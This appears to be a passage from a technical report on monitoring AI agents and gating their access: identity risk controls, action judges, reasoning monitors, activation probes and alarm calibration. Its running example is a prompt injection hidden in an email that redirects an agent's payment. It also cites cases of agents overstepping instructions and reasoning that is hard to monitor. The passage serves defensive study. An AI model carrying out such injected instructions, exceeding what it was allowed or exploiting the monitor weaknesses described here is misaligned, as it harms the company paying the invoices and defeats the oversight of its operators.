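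Tokens in these sessions can last up to 28 hours, compared with a normal 60 to 90 minutes, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026). Graslie, in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous*, argues that the longer token is safer because a critical event can end it at any time, whereas an ordinary token can be stopped only at renewal. But if the event doesn't arrive, a new 28-hour token allows 50,400 calls at the agent's pace, compared with 1,800 for a one-hour token. Office 365 IT Pros warns that extended lifetimes "aren't necessarily good".

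### How Microsoft Entra handles a risky agent

Entra also gives AI agents identities of their own. A service called ID Protection assigns them a risk level, and a policy engine called Conditional Access can block them on the basis of that level. In documentation from May 2026, Microsoft listed six detections that could raise an agent's risk:

- The agent targets resources it doesn't usually access.
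- It signs in more often than usual.
- It tries and fails to access resources it has no authorization for.
- It signs in on behalf of a user whom Entra already considers risky.
- An administrator confirms that someone has compromised the agent.
- Its activity matches attack patterns known to Microsoft.

Microsoft classed all six as offline at that time, meaning that it calculated the risk after a sign-in instead of detecting it during the sign-in, when it could respond immediately.

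Email 20 would probably trigger none of these detections. The agent uses its normal payment system and mail server, signs in no more often than before, and has permission for everything the hidden text asks for. Most of the detections look for signs of stolen or misused credentials, as the identity checks in older zero trust designs do.

Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026) shows that Microsoft's June revision of the documentation dropped the "preview" label from ID Protection for agents and introduced a learning mode. This mode suppresses behavioural alerts for agents with too little history, while a separate detection checks for malicious behaviour early in an agent's life.

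According to the revision, when an agent works with a user's delegated permissions, Entra attributes the risk to the user, so that a response to one compromised user session doesn't disrupt the agent for everyone else. This makes sense if an attacker has stolen an employee's login. But if the accounts-payable agent were using a clerk's permissions, an alarm about the agent's behaviour would count against the clerk, who has done nothing wrong.

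Conditional Access applies when an agent requests a token. *Conditional Access for Agent Identities in Microsoft Entra* (Farooque, 2026) describes the process as of January. Entra identifies the agent, finds the policies that apply to it, evaluates its risk and either issues the token or blocks it. Blocking was the only available response, and controls on sessions already under way did not apply to agents. A high risk rating could therefore stop an agent from getting its next token, but the token it already held stayed valid until it expired, unless the resource had another way to check.

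The company also has to turn this protection on. Microsoft warns that Entra allows every token request from an agent by default, so without a suitable policy it can record an agent as high risk and still issue it tokens. Microsoft's policy template blocks high-risk agents from all resources, but it starts in report-only mode and doesn't enforce the block until an administrator checks its likely effects and switches it on.

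A company could use these tools for a rough form of narrowing. Microsoft's *Conditional Access (CA)* (2026), a technical reference for a research prototype, lists low, medium and high risk as possible conditions and individual resources as possible targets. One policy could block medium-risk agents from only the payment system, and another could block high-risk agents from everything. To let an agent draft payments but not submit them, the company would have to make drafting and submitting separate resources.

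The prototype adds a check at each request. A small program called a sidecar handles the requests and stores the agent's latest risk level. A simulated security portal pushes each new level to the sidecar, which refuses requests if the administrator has blocked that level. The reference also describes an emergency shutdown of all agents, which blocks new tokens immediately and existing sessions within 30 to 60 seconds, because earlier decisions stay cached for that long. At one call every two seconds, an existing session could make 15 to 30 more calls, far fewer than an hour-long token would allow.

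### What Microsoft announced in October 2026

On 19 October, Microsoft announced new controls in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, a post by its vice president for identity (Abdo, 2026). Kovacs (2026) reported in *Microsoft Targets Rogue AI Agents With Dynamic Permissions, Risk Scoring* that the controls would grant access for each task and tighten it as an agent's risk rises. This is very close to using monitor outputs to narrow access.

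*How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works* (Bradley, 2026) distinguishes the three capabilities in the announcement. Dynamic Permissions starts an agent with little or no authority and gives it permissions for an approved task and only for that task's duration. Dynamic Agent Risk assesses the agent's changing behaviour and context. Dynamic Conditional Access responds by restricting access or requiring approval. Together they would form a loop from monitoring to enforcement.

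Bradley, a technical architect, tried the Dynamic Permissions preview on 17 November and concluded that the new page alone did not demonstrate the whole process Microsoft had described. The preview looks for excessive permissions in supported resources and offers to correct them. It also lets administrators prevent one agent from holding certain pairs of roles, such as creating invoices and approving payments. That rule would limit the damage from email 20 without any monitor. But many resource types were unsupported, and some applications returned the message "Unable to check".

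| Capability | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Risk detection for agents | Available, "preview" label dropped in June 2026 | Rates an agent's risk, after sign-in as of May 2026 |
| Conditional Access for agents | Available | Blocks a risky agent when it requests a token |
| Dynamic Permissions | Preview in November 2026 | Finds and corrects excessive permissions in supported resources |
| Dynamic Agent Risk | Announced in October 2026 | Would reassess risk as behaviour changes |
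| Dynamic Conditional Access | Announced in October 2026 | Would restrict access or require approval as risk rises |

Entra Diff's *Licensing Conditional Access* (2026) shows that Conditional Access for agents has required a licence for Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents, since at least August. Microsoft's Defender security software has separate real-time protection rules for agents, with an audit mode and a block mode, according to Microsoft's documentation.

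At its Ignite conference in November, Microsoft (2026) also previewed just-in-time access for AI agents, which grants privileges temporarily instead of permanently. Such a time limit restricts an agent even when no warning arrives. If the accounts-payable agent could submit payments for only ten minutes, a missed alarm would expose the company for ten minutes at most. But the fraudulent payment would still go through, because the agent submits it six seconds after reading the email.

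## What do the different monitors see, and when?

When the accounts-payable agent reaches email 20, a monitor could raise the alarm at any of several moments, depending on what it reads.

| Moment | Monitor that can respond |
|---|---|
| The mail server returns the email's text | A scanner for incoming content |
| The model processes the text | An activation probe, which reads the model's internal activations |
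| The model writes out its reasoning | A monitor of written reasoning |
| The model proposes the payment | A judge of proposed actions |
| The log records the call | An anomaly detector |

An early score leaves more time to narrow the agent's access, but it rests on less evidence because the agent has done less by then.

### Anomaly detectors over logs and tool sequences

An anomaly detector takes in the record of an agent's tool calls and measures how far it departs from normal. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses a classical method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Each step gets a surprise value, which is higher the less the step resembles normal operation, and the detector keeps a running total:

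new total = max(0, old total + surprise − allowance).

The alarm sounds when the total exceeds a limit. Suppose the allowance is 1 and the limit is 4. Ordinary calls with a surprise of 0.5 are below the allowance, so the total stays at zero. Calls with a surprise of 2.5 exceed the allowance by 1.5, so three in a row bring the total to 4.5 and set off the alarm. A single payment with a surprise of 3 adds only 2, which does not set it off. The method is better at catching an agent that gradually starts to misbehave than one that makes a single fraudulent payment.

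Other detectors learn from examples, and some are fast enough to run between steps. *Trajectory Guard* (2026), a small neural network, scores a sequence of steps in 32 milliseconds, compared with 556 to 734 milliseconds for a language model doing the same. *TrajAD* (2026) trains a language model with 4 billion parameters to check the agent's work at intervals and halt the agent before its next step if something is wrong.

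Their main weakness is unfamiliar work. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic agent runs. They then tested the detectors with the tool names hidden, to simulate a switch to unfamiliar tools, and on AgentDojo, a separate benchmark with recorded runs of five commercial models. They also included AlignmentCheck for comparison, a language-model judge from Meta that needs no training on either benchmark. The figures are AUROC scores, where 0.5 is chance.

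| Monitor | AgentDrift | AgentDrift, tool names hidden | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten features such as the length of the run, no tool names | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.482 |
| The same features plus a count of each tool's use | 0.879 | 0.787 | 0.473 |
| The same features plus the order of the tools | 0.936 | 0.674 | 0.513 |
| AlignmentCheck, running on Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 0.765 | 0.930 |

The detector that did best on familiar tools did worst on unfamiliar ones. It had a placeholder for unknown tools, but training included no unknown tools, so the placeholder's value was meaningless. At a fixed threshold, the share of harmless tasks it wrongly flagged rose from 4.5 to 73.7 per cent. Hiding some tool names at random during training largely fixed the false alarms but not the failure on AgentDojo.

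A detector that read the full text of each run scored 0.999 on AgentDrift and 0.520 on AgentDojo. Abbasi and colleagues found that each category of synthetic run had its own wording. For example, the token "2026" appeared in 74 per cent of the harmless training runs and 5 per cent of the attacked ones. The detector had learned to recognise how the data was generated, which doesn't help it detect attacks on agents in real use.

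These detectors take little compute, but they need a record of normal behavior. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) notes that one of them, TraceAegis, needs labelled templates for every scenario. A detector that reads only tool names and counts also can't distinguish a payment to the right account from one to the wrong account. Like Microsoft's detections for risky agents, it would probably not flag the agent's response to email 20.

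### Judges that read proposed actions

AlignmentCheck has a language model compare the agent's latest action with the user's request and the earlier actions, and decide whether the agent is working towards something the user never asked for. It relies on the model's general knowledge instead of training on examples, which probably explains why it did well on both benchmarks. Abbasi and colleagues caution that Meta had already evaluated the model's instructions on AgentDojo.

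The result also depends on the underlying model and the tasks. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, AlignmentCheck flagged 88 per cent of the hijacked AgentDojo runs and 4 per cent of the harmless ones. The same combination falsely flagged 31 per cent of AgentDrift's harmless runs, some of which resemble attacks.

Abbasi and colleagues ran the judge on recordings, whereas Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge that decides before each action runs. Claude Code is a programming agent, and its judge replaces the person who would otherwise approve commands. File reads and in-project edits skip the judge, so it adds no overhead to routine work. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools must wait for its decision.

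The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the tools' results. Anthropic removes the prose so that the agent can't talk the judge into approving something. It removes the tool results because hostile instructions in them could mislead the judge as well as the agent.

Anthropic acknowledges a drawback to this protection. If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the judge can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. The same problem arises with the accounts-payable agent. Without reading email 20, the judge could block the email that sends the ledger to a stranger, but it couldn't detect that the account number for the $9,400 payment came from hidden text.

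Anthropic covers part of this gap with a separate scanner that reads tool results before the agent does. If the content looks like a prompt injection, the scanner adds a warning to the agent's context. An access system could use the same warning as a risk signal. It would arrive earlier than any of the other signals, before the agent has processed the email.

Anthropic tested the judge on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. It blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless calls and missed 17 per cent of the dangerous ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't give the agent permission to overwrite the project's history.

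Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a controlled test in which 1,053 paid testers each received one plainly dangerous command among their approval requests. The testers caught 13.6 per cent of these commands, while the judge blocked 89 per cent of the same ones. The testers were working in a purpose-built environment with none of their own code at stake, which may have made them careless.

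Anthropic commissioned a test of 72 prompt injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models with the judge and scanner switched on. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded on average with them off, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about the value of a reviewer. Attacks succeeded 19 per cent of the time when the model had full access and 5.8 per cent of the time under OpenAI's own automatic review.

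### Monitors that read the model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act. A second model can read these steps and score them for signs of trouble. In principle it could catch the $9,400 payment, because an agent that follows hidden text often has no reason to conceal it and may write that the email told it to use a new account. Anthropic regards this monitoring as complementary to its judge, since the reasoning may reveal a harmful purpose behind an action that looks harmless.

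The reasoning comes before the tool call, so a gateway could hold the call until the monitor has read the reasoning. OpenAI's system for its internal coding agents was slower. A model reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its completion, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026). The whole invoice task takes little more than five minutes. Reading long stretches of reasoning with a capable model is also expensive.

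A chain-of-thought monitor can read only the reasoning that the model writes down. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) split monitorability into legibility, meaning whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, meaning whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. They had a language model grade both, and the reasoning of several leading models scored well on hard benchmarks. They say their measure doesn't replace tests against models that deliberately evade monitoring.

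*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that monitoring written reasoning sometimes fails even when the model can't do the task without that reasoning. The test was to change something in the prompt and check whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that the change was a key factor in the answer. It extends a score that Guan and colleagues developed in *Monitoring Monitorability*, so that the score counts only cases where the model needed its written reasoning.

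This monitor can also become more or less reliable with each new model. In earlier work, OpenAI found that models struggled to control their written reasoning even when told it was being monitored. The reasoning of its later model GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor. In a statement quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI warned that further declines like this would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. It is looking into alternatives, including activation monitoring. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points to models that reason in streams of numbers instead of words, which would leave no written record to monitor.

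### Activation probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a long list of numbers attached to it, its activation. A probe is a small classifier that reads these lists at one layer. The simplest version computes

score = σ( (1/*n*) Σ *w* · *x*ⱼ + *b* ).

Here *x*ⱼ is the activation of token *j*, and *n* is the number of tokens. The weights *w* set how much each number in the list counts towards suspicion, and *b* is a constant. The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. To train the probe, researchers run labelled examples through the model, save the activations and adjust *w* and *b* until the scores match the labels, leaving the model unchanged.

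Probe developers also have to choose which of the model's layers to read. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, 2025) compared layers on held-out training data and chose layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026) also used a layer from the middle of Gemini.

Pooling, the step that combines the token scores into one, can greatly change the result. Suppose email 20 has 1,000 tokens, of which 30 in a row are the hidden instruction. Before the probe applies the function σ, each harmless token scores −2 and each hidden one scores 4. The mean is −1.82, which gives a final score of 0.14, barely above the 0.12 for an email with no hidden text. If the probe instead averages every window of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average, it gets 4, for a final score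 of 0.98. A single token scoring 4 in a harmless email would raise its window's average only to −1.4, for a final score of 0.20.

Kramár and colleagues saw the same effect in practice. They trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on long prompts, some close to a million tokens.

| Monitor | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on harmless long prompts |
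|---|---|---|
| Probe, mean of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe, weighted mean with learned weights | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe, highest value of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Probe, highest weighted mean in any ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 6.1% | 0.7% |

An agent's context grows with every email it reads, so a probe that averages over the whole context would become less sensitive as the task went on. Training on long prompts also helped, but it took 22 times the resources.

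The windowed probe did worse on other attacks. It missed 26 per cent of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42 per cent of those that another model had reworded as a story, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14 and 21 per cent respectively. The probe's advantage is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models.

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes to recognize high-stakes conversations, in which a mistake could do serious harm. Plain and weighted averages over the conversation worked best, because the stakes usually depend on the whole of it. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent per conversation, the best probe detected 43 per cent of high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor detected 55 per cent. The probe used about a millionth as much computation as the language-model monitor.

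But a high-stakes call isn't necessarily suspicious. All 40 of the agent's payments could count as high-stakes, including the 39 legitimate ones. A probe like this could help decide which calls deserve a closer look, but a company that used the probe's score to narrow access would be restricting the agent for legitimate work.

### What a probe can add

A probe does not give access to hidden knowledge in the way that the phrase "reading the model's mind" might suggest. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, makes the point formally. Let *O* be everything in the visible history so far, *A* the activation and *Y* whether the agent goes on to do harm. For a fixed model, the text determines the activation, so *A* = *f*(*O*) and

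*I*(*Y*; *A* | *O*) = 0.

This means that once the full history is known, the activation adds no information about what the agent will do, so the best possible text monitor would do at least as well as the best possible probe.

No real monitor is the best possible one, though. The agent's model has already done a great deal of computation on email 20, and a probe can reuse it, just as looking at someone else's working saves time on a long multiplication even though the question fully determines the answer. In Gao's audit of four benchmarks, adding activations to a text-based monitor clearly improved detection on two but not on the other two.

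The ceiling also depends on the text monitor receiving everything, and Anthropic deliberately withholds some content from its judge. The activations may reflect the hidden instruction in email 20, which the judge never receives, so a probe could provide the missing information. But it would also bring back the risk Anthropic was avoiding, because an attacker writes part of the probe's input.

The other advantage is timing. The model computes its activations before it writes a word in response, so the score can be ready before the agent has proposed anything. Gao found that saving one layer's activations on a model with 7 billion parameters added no measurable delay to a single request, which took about 26 milliseconds, and added 0.067 per cent when the model handled eight requests at once. Running the probe adds further computation, but very little if the probe is linear.

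### Cascades

A cascade runs a monitor that needs little compute on every input and one that needs more on selected cases. Kramár and colleagues use a probe as the first monitor and set two thresholds for its score. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. A language model decides the cases in between. Sending about 8 per cent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either monitor alone, though the margins of error were wide.

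McKenzie and colleagues instead rank a whole batch of cases by the probe's score, send those nearest the middle to a language model, and average the two scores. This also beat either monitor alone for the same amount of compute. A live system would have to fix its cut-offs in advance, because it has to act on each call before it has seen the whole batch.

Anthropic's judge is itself a cascade, with the same model in both stages. First the model gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt. This stops 8.5 per cent of harmless calls. Only flagged calls go to the second stage, where the model reasons at length, and the false alarm rate falls to 0.4 per cent of calls. The average delay is

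first-stage time + share flagged × second-stage time.

If the first stage took 0.1 seconds, the second took 3 seconds, and the first flagged 8.5 per cent of calls, the average wait would be about 0.36 seconds per call. A flagged call would still wait 3.1 seconds.

The second stage reviews only the calls that the first stage flagged, so it can correct false alarms but can't catch dangerous calls that the first stage missed. It can also wrongly clear calls that the first stage was right to flag. The added reasoning reduced interruptions but let more dangerous calls through. On Anthropic's 52 real cases, the first stage alone missed 6.6 per cent and the two stages together missed 17 per cent.

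*AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed cascades that start with a probe. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer cascade for its internal agents, with activation probes followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. The probes inspect the model at every token it generates, according to *Rogue AI agents*. A cascade can also start with cheap rules. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) combines rules over the agent's log with a language model, because a model that reads every event costs more as the log grows.

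### Live decisions and later review

Content scanners, probes and judges are the best candidates for live access decisions. The scanner and the probe can score email 20 before the agent proposes a payment, and neither needs to slow the agent down much. The judge runs later but assesses the action itself, and a gateway can hold the payment until the judge finishes. Since the judge may not receive the email, it makes sense to count the earlier scores separately rather than treat the judge's approval as final.

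Log detectors that need a finished session belong in later review, as do investigations by a second agent or a person. A fast sequence detector can also run live, mainly to catch an agent that is drifting. Written reasoning could be used live or in review, but for now its cost and uneven reliability across models favour review, where it can also help a person understand why an agent made a payment.

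The choice also depends on who runs the model. A company that rents one over the internet can log tool calls and put a judge in front of its payment system, but it can't read the model's activations. The provider would have to run the probe, send the company the score, and check or retrain the probe whenever the model changed, because the weights *w* fit the activations of one version.

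## How accurate must a monitor be before its score can decide access?

A company choosing a monitor needs to know how many attacks the monitor detects at a threshold that rarely interrupts harmless work. AUROC, the figure researchers report most often, doesn't measure this.

### Why a high AUROC can hide a useless alarm

Suppose monitor A scores 8 per cent of harmless tasks above every attack, perhaps because they involve unusual but legitimate payments, and the rest below every attack. A random attack then outscores a random harmless task 92 per cent of the time, so monitor A's AUROC is 0.92.

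Now suppose the company will accept false alarms on at most 5 per cent of harmless tasks. The threshold then has to lie among the scores of the unusual tasks, above the score of every attack, so monitor A detects no attacks.

Monitor B scores 84 per cent of attacks above every harmless task and ranks the other 16 per cent no better than chance. Its AUROC is 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.92, the same as monitor A's. At the 5 per cent budget, monitor B detects about 85 per cent of attacks.

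### Gao's audit of four benchmarks

Gao tested how well monitors with high AUROC scores work as alarms, at budgets of 5 and 10 per cent. Each benchmark posed a different prediction problem:

- **Models Under Pressure**, from McKenzie and colleagues: is this input high-stakes?
- **LASR**: will the model Llama-3.2-3B refuse this request? The monitor has to answer before the model writes anything.
- **AgentDojo**: will an agent running Qwen2.5-7B carry out an injected instruction? The monitor scores the agent's first step after reading it.
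- **ST-WebAgentBench**: will a web agent fail its task in SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer records?

For each benchmark, Gao compared a text monitor, an activation probe and a combination of the two. Gao set the thresholds using separate harmless cases and fixed them before scoring the test cases. Each threshold had to keep false alarms within the budget with 95 per cent confidence.

| Monitor | AUROC | Detection at 5% budget | Actual false alarms | Detection at 10% budget | Actual false alarms |
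|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure, combined | 0.957 | 64% | 0.7% | 74% | 2.3% |
| LASR, combined | 0.935 | 72% | 2.4% | 78% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo, combined | 0.799 | 3% | 0% | 58% | 20% |
| AgentDojo, probe averaging all tokens | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, combined | 0.871 | No threshold possible | – | No threshold possible | – |

In the AgentDojo test, the agent attempted each case ten times and obeyed the injected instruction at least once in 38 cases. The probe that averaged all tokens had an AUROC of 0.92, but it caught none of these 38 cases at the 5 per cent budget.

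Part of the contrast comes from how Gao counted. The AUROC of 0.92 compares individual attempts, whereas the alarm results count whole cases. A case with ten attempts has ten chances to produce a high score by accident, which pushes the threshold up. At the 5 per cent budget, the text monitor detected 5 per cent of harmful cases when Gao counted all ten attempts and 36 per cent when Gao counted only one, though the single-attempt figure is based on just 14 harmful cases.

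The AgentDojo results also showed that a threshold can fail on new tasks. Thresholds meant to allow 10 per cent false alarms produced 19 to 20 per cent on the test cases. Gao calculated that the main probe would have only about a 0.2 per cent chance of producing so many false alarms if the calibration and test cases came from the same population. At thresholds meant to allow 5 per cent false alarms, every correct detection came from tasks in Slack, a workplace chat program. Both of the text monitor's false alarms also came from Slack tasks, giving it a false alarm rate of 14 per cent on those tasks and 2.7 per cent overall.

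Probes helped most at the 5 per cent budget, where adding one to the text monitor raised detection from 38 to 64 per cent on Models Under Pressure and from 61 to 72 per cent on LASR. At the 10 per cent budget, the gain on LASR shrank to 4 percentage points, and the 8-point gain on Models Under Pressure was within the margin of error.

Choosing a monitor by AUROC can lead to a worse alarm. In an exploratory test on LASR, Gao trained a probe for low false alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10 per cent false-alarm budget, detection rose from 78 to 81 per cent with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for the 5 per cent budget failed, cutting detection from 72 to 57 per cent.

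No monitor reached Gao's target of 80 per cent detection at both budgets, though that target was Gao's own choice and not a general standard. The audit has other limits too:

- The models were small. Both agent benchmarks used a model with 7 billion parameters, and the probes read only one of its layers.
- AgentDojo covered one type of attack and four small groups of tasks. Its 38 harmful cases fell short of the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance.
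- Gao had already seen earlier results on Models Under Pressure and LASR.
- Gao did not test attackers who adapt to the monitor, or measure the cost of reviewing and blocking.

The audit therefore shows that a probe with a high AUROC can still be a poor alarm, but it does not show that probes on larger models would do as badly.

### How false alarms add up during a task

Even a low false alarm rate per check can add up over a task, as in the earlier example of 40 harmless emails. If the monitor wrongly flags a harmless check with probability *p*, it passes *n* independent checks with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

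1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The table applies this formula to a 5 per cent rate and to the 0.4 per cent per call that Anthropic measured for its judge of proposed actions.

| Checks in the task | False alarm in the task, at 5% per check | At 0.4% per check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 23% | 2% |
| 10 | 40% | 4% |
| 20 | 64% | 8% |
| 160 | Over 99.9% | 47% |

The accounts-payable agent makes 160 calls in each task. To keep false alarms to 5 per cent of tasks, a monitor that checks every call must wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 3,100 calls (1 − 0.95^(1/160)).

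*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) reports this build-up in an experiment with two agents. One agent held a secret, such as a password-like token, and the other pressed for it for up to 20 rounds. A probe read the first agent's activations before each call and had an AUROC of 0.98. With the threshold set to flag 5 per cent of harmless calls, the probe caught 82 per cent of the calls that leaked the secret. But stopping the agent at any alarm would have ended most of the harmless runs.

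Real checks are rarely independent. If the monitor wrongly flags one supplier's email footer, its false alarms will cluster in the tasks that involve that supplier. Gao notes that without the independence assumption, the false-alarm rate per task can be anywhere from *p*, the rate per check, to *n* × *p* for *n* checks, capped at 100 per cent. For 20 checks at 5 per cent each, the range is 5 to 100 per cent, so the company has to measure false alarms per task directly.

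Running several monitors at once has the same effect. In *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for agents that spend money, seven detectors each had a 10 per cent budget but together sent 47 per cent of cases to review, close to the 52 per cent the formula predicts. The benchmark therefore sets the budget for the combined score instead.

An agent that runs all day has no natural end of task, so its false-alarm budget has to cover a period of time. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) sets this kind of budget for detectors in industrial plants. A detector that checks every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day. It raises about three false alarms a day at a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, and about 29 at 1 per cent.

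### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

A company can set a threshold by running the monitor on *m* harmless tasks and using the highest score. Other harmless tasks may still exceed that threshold, because the sample's scores may be unusually low by chance.

Imagine the ideal threshold, which exactly 5 per cent of all harmless tasks exceed. The company's threshold can be too low only if all *m* of its tasks happen to score at or below the ideal one. If the tasks are independent, the chance of that is at most 0.95ᵐ. For 95 per cent confidence, this chance must be no more than 5 per cent:

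0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, so *m* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4.

The company therefore needs at least 59 independent harmless tasks. Smaller budgets require many more.

| False alarm budget | Harmless tasks needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

With exactly 59 tasks, the threshold has to be the highest score in the sample, and a single odd invoice could push it above the scores of most attacks. A larger sample allows a lower threshold. With 372 harmless cases on LASR, Gao could use the twelfth-highest score and still be 95 per cent confident of staying within the 5 per cent budget. ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 suitable harmless cases, too few even for a 10 per cent budget, so Gao's rule never raised an alarm and, as Gao points out, the lack of false alarms was no achievement.

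The 160 calls in one invoice task count as one case for this purpose, because the same emails and ledger influence all of them. Meeting a minimum number of harmless tasks also does not measure detection, which the company has to measure on attacks. In Gao's AgentDojo test, the main probe detected 2 of 38 harmful cases at the 5 per cent budget, a rate of about 5 per cent with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.6 to 18 per cent.

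### Calibrating on whole tasks

A company can set the threshold from the monitor's highest score in each harmless task. Each task then counts as one case, so the company doesn't have to assume anything about how the scores within a task depend on each other.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, did this with conformal risk control, a method for setting thresholds with a guaranteed average error rate. Applied to false alarms, it chooses the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

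(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ budget,

where *n* is the number of harmless calibration tasks and *k* is how many of them the threshold would flag. With 99 tasks and a 5 per cent budget, the threshold may flag at most four. The extra 1 in the numerator treats the next harmless task as if it would also cause a false alarm.

This method can work with only 19 tasks, since (0 + 1) / (19 + 1) is 5 per cent. It needs fewer than 59 because its guarantee is weaker. It keeps false alarms within the budget on average over possible calibration samples, but the company has only one sample, which may produce a threshold that raises too many false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues also tested a version whose guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, which requires a more cautious threshold and usually more data. Either version can cap missed attacks instead, but the false alarm rate then has no cap.

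Conformal risk control assumes that the calibration tasks and future tasks are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order wouldn't change their joint probability. This assumption fails if the company takes on a new kind of supplier. Attackers can also deliberately violate it, so a system needs protections that don't depend on the monitor.

*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) applies the method to complete agent runs, including document searches and tool calls. It caps the number of accepted runs that went wrong, as a share of all runs. If attacks are rare, a system can stay under the cap by accepting every task. When 1 task in 1,000 is compromised, for example, doing so keeps the share at 0.1 per cent, well below a 5 per cent cap. A useful cap would have to be below 0.1 per cent, which requires at least 1,000 calibration runs under the paper's formula.

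#### Sequential tests

A threshold on the highest score ignores evidence that builds up over several steps. A sequential test combines the scores so far. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, calculate this ratio after each step:

*M* = probability of these scores in a failing run / probability of these scores in a successful run.

In a successful run, *M* behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 dollar and plays a fair game. The gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. This rule, called Ville's inequality, also limits the false alarm rate for an alarm at *M* = 20 to at most 5 per cent per run, however long the run lasts.

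Suppose the monitor gives each email one score, the scores are independent, and 40 per cent of them are high in compromised tasks, compared with 5 per cent in harmless ones. Each high score multiplies *M* by 0.40 / 0.05 = 8, and each low score multiplies it by 0.60 / 0.95 = 0.63. Two high scores at the start of a task bring *M* to 64 and set off the alarm.

But if the accounts-payable agent has already read 19 harmless emails, *M* has fallen to about 0.00016. *M* would then need six high scores in a row to reach 20, and by then the agent would have sent the fraudulent payment. This simple test is designed to detect a task that was bad from the start, whereas a prompt injection turns a good task bad partway through. E-valuator learns the ratio from whole score histories, so it could learn to react to sudden jumps if its calibration runs included enough of them.

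Ville's inequality holds only if the probabilities are exact, but E-valuator estimates them. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore set the threshold from the highest value of *M* in each successful calibration run, with the same minimum sample size as above. They tested E-valuator on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several steps, with a false-alarm budget of 40 per cent, which is far too high for most access decisions. It detected 78 per cent of failing runs, with 31 per cent false alarms. Applying the same kind of calibration to the raw scores detected only 36 per cent, with 12 per cent false alarms.

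Schirmer and colleagues compared E-valuator with their simple threshold. Neither was consistently better at detection, but the simple threshold raised alarms earlier. Both methods depended on the quality of the scores. When a general safety classifier scored conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, detection stayed below 80 per cent.

An alarm has to arrive before the harmful call. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to predict when an agent would fail its task. With false alarms nominally limited to 10 per cent of successful runs, it detected between 56 and 93 per cent of failures, depending on the benchmark. Some older methods also detected most failures on three of the four benchmarks, but usually just before the run ended. These were mostly ordinary failures, not attacks, so the detection rates may not carry over to prompt injection.

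### When the model, tools or tasks change

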